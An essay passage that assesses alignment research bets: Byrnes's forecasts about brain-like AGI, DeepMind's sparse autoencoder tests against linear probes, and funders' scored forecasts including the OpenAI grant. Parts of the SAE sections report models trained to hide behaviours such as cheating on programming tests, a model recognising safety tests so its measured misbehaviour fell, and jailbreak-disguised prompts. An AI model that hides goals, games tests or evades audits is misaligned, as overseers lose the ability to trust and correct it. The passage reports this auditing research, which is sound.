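| April 2023 | Language models are so far ahead of other approaches that they will either plateau soon or win the race | No plateau after more than three and a half years |
| December 2025 | They will probably plateau before AGI; "any day now, right?" | No plateau in 2026 either |
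| January 2026 | Current models fall "comically short" of founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help | No known success, but the task takes years |
| 2026 | A model that has never seen linear algebra couldn't learn it from textbooks in its prompt well enough to extend it | Untested when Byrnes proposed it |
| 2026 | Models use existing concepts well but are bad at inventing new ones | Nobody can score it without a definition of a new concept |
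| June 2026 | Models will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI | Open, with no date |

The claim about linear algebra, from *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, is the best of these because it describes an experiment. Developers would train a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, put several textbooks on the subject into its prompt, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

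His reason is that a language model produces each token by passing everything in its prompt through a fixed number of layers, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks a model would have to rebuild this whole chain of ideas for every token, and would run out of layers. A student who spends weeks with the same textbooks changes her brain as she learns, so she doesn't have to rebuild the earlier ideas each time.

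A critic replied that models can write notes to themselves, so the first layer can read on the next pass what the last layer worked out. With enough reinforcement learning, the critic added, a model might become very good at writing explanations for itself. Byrnes answered that the notes just make the textbook longer, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass. Another reader found this convincing but wondered why feeding the last layer's output straight back to the first would help if notes wouldn't.

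The critic's other point is a stronger objection to the agenda. AI research already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to find, so models might automate most of it without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes could then be right in the argument about textbooks, and language models could still transform the world before brain-like AGI is built.

His claim about new concepts is harder to test. To support it, he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive achievements, hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frames. A model could therefore prove a difficult theorem without refuting the claim, as long as the proof used ideas that people already had. Nobody can score the claim properly until someone defines "conceptual frame".

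Some people at Anthropic made predictions in the opposite direction. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei thought continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, might be easier than it seems, and that the researcher Sholto Douglas expected someone to solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* forecast more modestly that better notes and memory would make a version of it quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The last two forecasts have dates, which most of Byrnes's lack, but "satisfying" is about as vague as "plateau". In July 2026, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten were still discussing models whose weights developers freeze before release. Byrnes wouldn't count better notes as real continual learning, nor did he count a method, raised by a reader, for quickly turning documents into changes to a model's weights.

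### Lower the odds, move the date or change the terms

When language models do better than a sceptic expected, the sceptic can lower their probability that some other kind of AI will be the one that matters. Byrnes has barely done so. The 2024 revision keeps the ">>50%", and in his review of 2025 he describes a threat model that hasn't changed since 2019. He granted in June 2026 that language models might be able to take over the world without becoming "a proper superintelligence", though he'd bet against it.

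Lowering the number would have done little harm to his case. Suppose he began at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the progress since 2022 was twice as likely if language models lead all the way to AGI as if they don't. The odds would fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. That is still high enough to justify a small research programme, and admitting the drop would have made his other forecasts more credible.

He also hasn't really moved a date, because he never set one for the plateau. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, from January 2026, he forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less. He jokes that he would bet at even odds on "between zero and infinity years". This is an honest way to express ignorance, but no outcome could count against the forecast.

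Byrnes has mainly responded by changing the terms. In June 2026 he added a note to the 2023 post saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines get stronger every year but will never take over the world. Similarly, language models might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter more.

He may well have meant this all along. In December 2025 he had already written that language models would become "ever-more-amazing tools" without becoming a species that could run the world by itself. But the change makes the forecast harder to disprove. In 2023 he assumed that language models would either plateau soon or win, so each further year of rapid progress was evidence that they would win. Under the new wording, rapid progress is evidence of that only if it reaches the particular things he thinks models can't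 do. The linear algebra test and the billion-dollar company partly make up for this, because they are concrete examples of those things.

Byrnes also broadened his use of the term "language model" in a way that makes his forecast easier to refute. In 2023 he believed that AI would need reinforcement learning at its centre to become dangerous, and that training on human feedback was too minor to count. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. Byrnes could have argued that the results weren't really language models any more, so his forecast didn't apply to them. Instead, he said in June 2026 that the term obviously includes models with this training, and with more and better versions of it. If such a model becomes able to run the world, his forecast will have been wrong.

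Byrnes could also defend his agenda if language models invent the next kind of AI. He expects people to do most of that work, but says it hardly matters for technical alignment if language models do it instead. The technical problem would be the same either way, but working on it now could be much less useful if language models do the inventing. Models good enough to invent brain-like AGI might also be good enough to work out how to write its reward function, and they would know far more about the design than Byrnes can today.

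### Evidence available now

Neuroscientists can test Byrnes's model of the brain without waiting for the AI to be built. They disagree about learning from scratch. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the idea's supporters, and expects strong disagreement from Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists, who think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If Pinker's side is right, an AI that copied the brain would need a lot of built-in knowledge that Byrnes's version leaves out. Byrnes also fully expects that human social behaviour, like that of rodents, depends on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. If careful research found that compassion had no such source, he would no longer have a biological model for his plan to copy human instincts.

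Neuroscience findings that confirm Byrnes's account of the brain would support the agenda less than contrary findings would hurt it, because engineers might never copy the brain even if he has described it perfectly. An accurate description would make the brain easier to copy, though. Byrnes thinks engineers need to understand only how the brain learns, not everything it has learned, just as someone can train an image-recognition network without knowing what each part of the finished network does.

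Researchers can also put his proposed drives into small model-based agents. For example, they could reward an agent for an overseer's approval and see whether it still follows the rules when the overseer is gone. Failure would count against the plan, but success would be only weak evidence for it, because Byrnes himself argues that reward functions that work on weak agents can fail catastrophically on strong ones.

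For the applicability condition, supporters could predict that by a specific year a model-based agent will learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience better than the best language model can. Anyone could also run an easier version of the linear algebra test by inventing a new branch of mathematics with the same depth of interlocking concepts, so that they wouldn't need to filter the training data. If a language model mastered it from a textbook and went on to prove interesting new theorems, Byrnes would lose one of his main reasons for thinking that language models will fall short.

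Finally, the work itself doesn't depend on what language models do. Byrnes compares his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud. He has two kinds of plan for aligning brain-like AGI, and thinks both have severe problems that may have no solution. One is to give the AI a particular desire directly, such as wanting to obey the law, but the desire might not last as the AI learns new concepts. The other is to give it something like human social instincts. Those may produce decent behaviour only in agents that think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power, and he doubts that anyone could keep an AGI under those conditions.

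He is unusually frank about this, and he set a concrete aim for 2026, which was to make progress towards either a solution, including pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, or a proof that none exists. If he has neither after several more years, he can't blame language models. He hasn't said how many years without either would be too many. His closest thing to a stopping rule is his concession about prosaic AGI being five years away, but he has never said what evidence would convince him that it is.

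## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a bet dropped after a test

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, can test their methods on existing networks, whereas Byrnes may wait decades to find out whether anyone builds the kind of AI he studies. By 2024 many of them were working on a method called the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

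### A dictionary for a network's activity

Each layer of a language model turns a token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Most of these numbers are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

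An SAE is a separate network that tries to recover these patterns. Leaving out a constant, it approximates a list of activations x by a sum:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are patterns, usually called features, from a dictionary the SAE has learned, and each z measures how strongly one of them is present. The dictionary is large, but nearly all the z's should be zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a small Google model with 2,304 activations per token. Their SAEs had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

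Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule for working out the z's, to make this quantity as small as possible on average over a lot of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second adds up the sizes of the z's, so minimising it pushes most of them to zero. The weight λ sets how much accuracy to give up for more zeros. DeepMind's SAEs used a variant that penalises the number of active features instead of their sizes.

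Neither term has anything to do with meaning. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for, typically by showing a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and asking what the first group has in common. Early SAEs had features for Arabic text and DNA sequences, and Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company turned that feature up, its chatbot brought the bridge into almost every answer.

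If this worked for any activation, researchers could look inside a model for signs that it was deceiving someone, and turn down the features responsible. Some people hoped for "enumerative safety", a complete and accurate account of what a model is computing. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

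Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check an SAE against, so researchers mostly measured how accurately an SAE reproduced the model's activations with a given number of active features. They kept improving this score without knowing how good it had to be for SAEs to be useful.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already let people do something new. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot, including when users disguise it in unfamiliar ways.

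The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, which takes very little compute. An SAE probe works the same way but uses one feature or a few dozen instead of all the activations. The team expected it to have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but not on familiar ones. A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. One made from a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, seemed more likely to pick up what makes a request harmful.

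The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to break its rules. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The team used another 1,014 prompts of the same kinds as a check. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks such as repeating the text in capitals.

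The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe, using activations from a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and the check, and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training prompts and handled new prompts of the same kinds, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. The gap was small in absolute terms, but it was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

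Another experiment suggests part of the reason. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's approximation x̂ instead of the original activations x. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. The SAEs were losing information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs in one respect, because they helped the team clean the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The team found that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar flaws. They think they could have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

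### What the team had committed to

The prediction was specific and could easily have failed. But Smith and colleagues reported it together with the result, so it isn't quite an advance prediction, and outsiders have to trust that it came first. That isn't hard to believe, because people who have worked on a method for a year have little reason to invent a prediction that makes that method look worse.

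The team did not commit in advance to ending the work if the result was bad. By its own account, a good result would have been a sign that SAEs deserved more work, and a bad one would at least have left a benchmark for measuring future SAEs. Afterwards the researchers called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own".

Similar results from other people persuaded them. Simpler methods had also beaten SAEs at removing dangerous knowledge from models and at steering what models write. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of probes, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They imagined someone who tries several standard kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. If SAE probes were added to the options, this person would have chosen one for 14 of the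 113 tasks, and the average final score would have been slightly lower.

The researchers hoped SAEs would do better when training examples were scarce, imbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when the prompts changed, but found no consistent advantage in those cases either. One feature seemed to recognise the phrase "living room" and scored 0.99 in English. When they translated the prompts into French, it scored 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

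Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they combined features from the whole prompt instead of using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. Then they gave ordinary probes a good way to combine information across the prompt too, and the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which says "we really wanted SAEs to win", describes this as part of a pattern in which early gains disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

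DeepMind's team treated this as outside evidence, but the two results are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who runs the team, worked on both projects.

Smith and colleagues could have protected SAEs by questioning their own test. They list several possible explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. In hindsight, they weren't sure that the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. A determined supporter could have blamed the whole failure on that assumption, which belongs to what Lakatos called the protective belt. The team admitted the doubt and lowered its estimate of SAEs anyway. It stopped most basic research on them and moved to other topics, but it kept them as a tool and didn't rule out returning to them.

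### Two weeks to show signs of life

Later in 2025 the team turned this experience into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by tracking how well SAEs reproduced activations, and had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would be useful. It now wants researchers to choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models, where success would convince them that they were getting closer to making AI safe. It also wants them to try the simplest methods first.

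One of its examples is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They found the pattern without an SAE, and SAEs did no better. DeepMind's team says it would certainly have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would help with this.

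The policy includes something close to a stopping rule. Researchers exploring an idea should set a time limit in advance, and the team itself aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. If they haven't found a proxy task by then, they may extend the limit once. However, the policy also lets them choose the task after they see what they have found. Someone who picks the task afterwards will often find one that makes an insight look useful, so the insight should then have to pass a second test on a task chosen beforehand.

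Critics think the policy will stop people from making deep discoveries. One commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Prout's supporters certainly couldn't have met a two-week limit. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge every method against simple rivals, they will keep whatever wins, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The team accepts that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it. This argument for a portfolio of bets is reasonable as long as somebody still checks on the slower ones.

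### Whether it was the wrong test

One reader of the March results argued that SAEs had been bound to lose to linear probes. If you have clean examples of a concept, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding it, while an SAE throws some information away first. The model might also have its own concept that differs slightly from harmful intent, and interpretability researchers should care about the model's version. The reader suggested testing whether SAE features predict what a model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a fairer test, but the reader didn't predict which method would do better.

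Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) generalized a similar thought in *Position*, arguing that SAEs may be worse for acting on concepts people can already name, as in detecting harmful intent, but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Their examples of discovery include a method that uses SAEs to find what makes people click on news headlines. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, and people found them more helpful. Anthropic also used a closely related method to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After the model ended the first line with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, which suggests that the model was planning the end of the next line.

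An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check a hypothesis about headlines without using the SAE again. But Peng and colleagues based their distinction on results that were already known, so its fit with those results is weak support. They also say that SAEs may yet do well on known concepts, so a success there wouldn't count against their argument. Their list of future uses, which includes discovering undesirable behaviours in language models, could more easily be proved wrong.

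Marks, whose work at Anthropic includes SAEs, replied instead that he had never expected SAEs to reveal everything in a model, and agreed that people who had expected this should change their minds. As evidence, he cited his own earlier statements, including one from April 2024 that a poor understanding of a model might already be enough for useful safety work. People who make an ex-ante defence usually lack this kind of record.

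Marks thinks interpretability will be most valuable when nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. For instance, people may be unable to tell an AI that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer they believe. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. They did this without labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Later, a simple method that deletes words also did well on the task, and Marks became less confident that the SAE method would work on harder cases.

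### Looking for hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, 2026) is the most direct test so far of SAEs as a tool for discovery. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests or cheating on programming tests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, a second AI that wrote varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

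SAEs did help in one case. The agent discovered a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 with SAEs, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. The agent also failed to follow up on some good evidence. SAE features for a model that cheated on programming tests pointed towards competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more out of SAEs, though it might get more out of the other tools as well.

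This counts against the claim that SAEs are especially good at finding the unexpected, at least in audits. SAEs also have newer competitors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. It was better than every other method that examines a model's internals, including SAEs, at extracting secrets from models trained to keep them.

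More recent results are more favourable to the general idea. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used learned features to uncover planted goals, such as promoting a brand of mousse, and suppressing the features removed the behaviour. An ordinary SAE trained for one of the models was less helpful, with its first relevant feature ranked 12th. The researchers ranked features by comparing cases with the planted goal to controls without it, which an auditor of a real model may not be able to do.

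It is still unclear what SAEs learn. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with some parts frozen at, or close to, random values. Their features were almost as easy to explain as those of normal SAEs (0.87 against 0.90), and a few of them could detect concepts almost as well (0.69 against 0.72). An easily labelled feature is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a concept the model uses. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), an SAE had features matching 58 concepts that medical experts had marked in descriptions of clinical trials, against 19 for a random dictionary. This need not contradict the earlier result, because the random dictionary was entirely untrained, while Korznikov and colleagues froze only part of each SAE and trained the rest. Training clearly helps, but it may do so without finding the model's real concepts.

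Some supporters took up the original challenge, including the company Goodfire. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reported that SAE probes for personal information moved from artificial training data to real data much better than other probes did. DeepMind's team, which had expected this kind of success in its own test, calls the result an interesting counterpoint but notes that the SAE probes did worse than the others when the data was only in English. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that studies differ in their features, their classifiers and the methods they compare SAEs against, so results that seem to conflict may not.

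*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) gives the reply closest to what Lakatos wanted. It attributes the problem to how SAEs are trained and proposes a change that should improve their performance on unfamiliar data, a prediction that could have failed. The change helped substantially, but probes on the original activations still performed better.

### A rival for the price of a few labels

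SAEs can help only if AI consists of networks whose activations people can read. This was already true in 2024, so nobody could blame SAEs' disappointing results on the wrong kind of AI having arrived. Supporters could still say that SAEs needed more work, but researchers can check that by training better ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs developed over about 14 months and found no statistically significant improvement on ordinary probing tasks.

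The comparison with a simpler method, the linear probe, mattered just as much. With enough features, SAE probes did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts and fairly well on unfamiliar ones, so the team could have announced a success if it had tested only SAEs. The linear probe used the same activations and labels, so the team could compare the two scores without deciding how good a score ought to be. Agent foundations has never had a test like this, because no simpler method does the same job on the same systems.

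Comparison with a simple baseline can show that a method isn't worth the effort on some task, but not that the ideas behind it are false. The baseline may also have weaknesses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes fail too when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Probes also need labelled examples, and people may be unable to label the deceptions of an AI much more capable than they are. Researchers can imitate that situation today by withholding the labels from both methods, as Marks and colleagues did in the experiment on professions.

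Any defence of SAEs as a reasonable bet therefore has to rest on what people knew when they chose them. Starting the work was reasonable, because the early features were surprisingly readable and a general way to read activations would have been very valuable. But not all the scepticism came after the results. One commenter on the team's new policy, who called the outcome entirely foreseeable, had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety. It is harder to defend spending most of 2024 on better SAEs before comparing them with linear probes, which researchers had been using since at least 2016.

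## Forecasts recorded by research funders

DeepMind's team could test sparse autoencoders on existing networks, but most alignment research can't be checked so directly. When someone gives an agenda a 10% chance, as Dewey did with a mature version of HRAD, a single failure is very little evidence of whether 10% was right. But a funder that makes hundreds of bets can score them together.

Suppose a funder gives each of its independent bets a 10% chance of success, and a critic gives each 1%. If the funder is right, the probability that ten bets all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the probability that fifty all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the critic is right, those probabilities are about 90% and 61%. An outsider who starts at even odds between the two estimates would still give the funder's a 28% chance of being right after ten failures, but less than 1% after fifty.

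Bets on the form that AI will take aren't independent, however. Suppose a funder backs fifty agendas that will work only if AI takes the form of explicitly designed reasoners. The funder gives that a 20% chance, and gives each agenda a 50% chance of succeeding if it happens. Each agenda's overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, as before. But in the other 80% of cases all fifty fail, so the funder should expect fifty failures. A critic who gives each agenda only a 2% chance even if AI does take that form would expect fifty failures with a probability of about 87%. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.87. This lowers the outsider's probability that the funder was right only from 50% to 48%, so the fifty bets are hardly more informative than one.

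Spreading the money across agendas can have the opposite effect. Suppose a funder believes that exactly one of ten kinds of AI will arrive, each with a 10% chance. The funder backs one agenda for each kind, believing it is certain to work if that kind arrives. These beliefs imply that exactly one agenda will succeed, so if all ten fail, the funder was wrong about something. Real agendas are never that certain, but a funder who follows the portfolio argument properly has fewer excuses if they all fail.

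Funders can also score forecasts about the work itself, such as whether a team will publish a result by a given date. These forecasts depend much less on what kind of AI is eventually built. One large funder of alignment research has been recording them for years.

### Expecting most grants to fail

Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the 2016 reviews of MIRI, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 but says its mission remains the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its attitude to risk goes back to *Hits-based giving*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders. Karnofsky (2016) compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths with one that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considers them equally good because both prevent 500 deaths on average, and he is willing to fund work that is more than 90%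 likely to fail.

Karnofsky suspects that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does. One such success could make up for a great many of a foundation's failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was, by one account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

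In the essay, Karnofsky also says that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a case that staff can fully justify in writing. He expects outsiders to think that such a funder is overconfident and underinformed, and accepts some risk that they will be right. This approach makes sense if the best ideas look strange at first, but it also gives the funder an answer to almost any criticism in advance. If a grant fails, the funder can say that it expected most grants to fail. If experts objected, it can say that it never promised to follow them, and if the published reasons are thin, it can say that the real ones may have been too complicated to write down.

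People used the essay this way in an online argument about the $3.75 million grant to MIRI in 2017. A philosopher of science complained that the published explanation was extremely brief and relied on one anonymous reviewer, whose reasoning the funder said it had no permission to share. A defender replied by quoting the principles of hits-based giving. The critic answered, correctly, that any charity could put such principles on its website, and that they don't help anyone judge whether its grants are effective. Karnofsky separates hits-based giving from arrogance by asking staff to admit their doubts, study the objections and behave honestly, but staff could follow all of these good rules and still never fund a hit.

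The obvious way to test funders' bets is to count the hits. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, suspected that the famous successes might reflect survivorship bias, with people remembering the winners and forgetting everything else the same foundations paid for. Wildeford offered $1,500 to anyone who would take a group such as the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and divide the value of their biggest hits by their total spending. A later version of the plan, with a larger reward, would have had judges rank 40 grants without knowing which foundations or agencies had made them. In August 2017 Wildeford reported that the data weren't available, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and existing records typically started after 2000.

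Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the policy, names some of the funder's own hits. In 2017 the funder began supporting David Baker's laboratory, which was applying machine learning to protein design, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The statement also names disappointments, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness that never secured most of the proposed money. None of the examples is an alignment agenda, and selected examples can't show how often the funder's long shots succeed. Under the policy, the funder doesn't support a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, which makes the policy harder to abuse.

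### Scoring 743 forecasts

Open Philanthropy started recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. When staff recommend a grant, they can fill in a table with a prediction, a probability and a date. For example, someone might give a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain by 1 January 2018. Later, usually when the grant comes up for renewal, the same person marks the prediction true or false.

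There are two common ways to judge such a list. One is to check its calibration, and the other is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The seven hits contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and the three misses (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 each, so the score is 0.21. A second forecaster, who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that didn't, would score 0.01. The second forecaster has better resolution, which is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from events that won't.

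By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that staff had marked as true or false. Calibration was reasonably good over most of the range. The clearest exception was the eight predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time. Predictions with an average probability of 6% came true 12% of the time.

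That last figure matters most for long shots, and it isn't evidence that staff exaggerated the odds. Nor is it evidence that their boldest grants were good, because the form encourages staff to predict what they fear as well as what they hope for, and some of these unlikely events may have been things going wrong.

The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. A calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 68% or a 32% chance would have scored about the same as the staff. About half of the predictions came true, so a forecaster's resolution could range from 0 to 0.25. By Prieto's figures, the staff's was 0.037. They knew roughly how uncertain they were, but they weren't good at telling which things would happen. Prieto noted that most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and wasn't sure that spending more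 time on them would be worthwhile.

These numbers have several limitations. Staff chose their own questions and usually marked their own answers, so they could pick easy questions or score ambiguous results generously, perhaps without noticing. They hadn't yet scored 487 of the predictions that were due, and had marked another 115 as "not assessed". Many of the missing scores were for grants that might be renewed, which are unlikely to be a random sample. Each grant write-up also contained three to eight predictions, and several can fail at once if, for example, a grantee loses its director. Prieto's margins of error assume the predictions are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

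Other funders could also record and review their forecasts. GiveWell, which recommends charities, put its forecasts into a database. It had made 660 between 2021 and 2023, and it reviewed the 198 that were about grants and had results. It called its score reasonable but concluded that the exercise needed a lot of work before it would be really useful.

Still, a record like this gives an outsider some reason to believe a funder who says "we thought this had a 30% chance". MIRI's employee made a similar claim about calibration without such a record to support it. But the record mostly covers whether grantees hire people, publish and win policy changes. Someone can be well calibrated about these and badly wrong about whether a theory of ideal reasoning would help engineers in a world that never came about, and nobody will ever be able to score that forecast.

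Some recorded questions are also about the funder's own opinion. Prieto's examples include an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant and a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work very good. If the funder and the expert share a mistaken view of what is useful, both predictions can come true even if the research isn't useful.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017, about a year after it began recording forecasts, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. People still argue about whether the grant was a reasonable bet. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and another board member were to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from OpenAI's use of the money.

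Some critics objected straight away, so hindsight can't explain their view. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* considers two possibilities. If OpenAI was doing research that could lead to superintelligence, its existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and publishing its results would help developers who cared less about safety. If it wasn't, it was drawing money, attention and talented people away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the real problem.

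The first half of this has held up, since OpenAI's research led to some of the most capable AI in the world and many companies now compete to build it. But the post calls the second possibility more likely. Its argument also has the same weakness as Christiano's case for prosaic alignment, because it reaches the same conclusion whatever kind of research OpenAI was doing.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made a narrower objection. Donors had pledged about $1 billion to OpenAI, so the $30 million grant was only 3% of its eventual funds. Hoffman inferred that OpenAI must also be getting the funder's endorsement in return for the board seat, and worried that within a year or two people would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work on AI safety. In the comments, defenders suggested that OpenAI had much less than $1 billion in the bank,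 or that the money was for a safety project that had to stay secret. Hoffman replied that people kept attributing secret plans to the funder, often incompatible ones, and that it was better to consider only the reasons it had actually given. An ex-ante defence should also rely only on the funder's stated reasons, because an outsider can always invent a good one.

The argument resumed after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days. A critic called the grant a bad decision even on what was known when it was made, because private companies rarely turn down huge profits, and cited the board's failure to remove Altman as evidence that the seat had achieved little. A defender answered that prediction markets had given a substantial chance that Altman would stay away, and that if he had, the critic wouldn't have called the effect on governance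 underwhelming. The market prices guard well against outcome bias because traders set them before they knew the result. But they show only that the outcome was uncertain in 2023, and are weak evidence of what people should have expected in 2017.

Others have argued about how much the grant sped up AI. One defender imagined that it made the race 0.001% faster but OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. An opponent thought a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the same 5% gain in focus, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change their mind. Nobody recorded estimates of either effect in 2017 or has measured them since.

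Open Philanthropy recorded some expectations about its OpenAI grant. It wrote that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization". That was a good forecast about a company less than two years old, but it doesn't show that a board seat would make the company safer, and critics could use it to argue that the grant was more dangerous than it looked. The funder also listed questions for later reviews, such as whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but published no probabilities for the answers. Staff may have recorded some internally, but the form made this optional.

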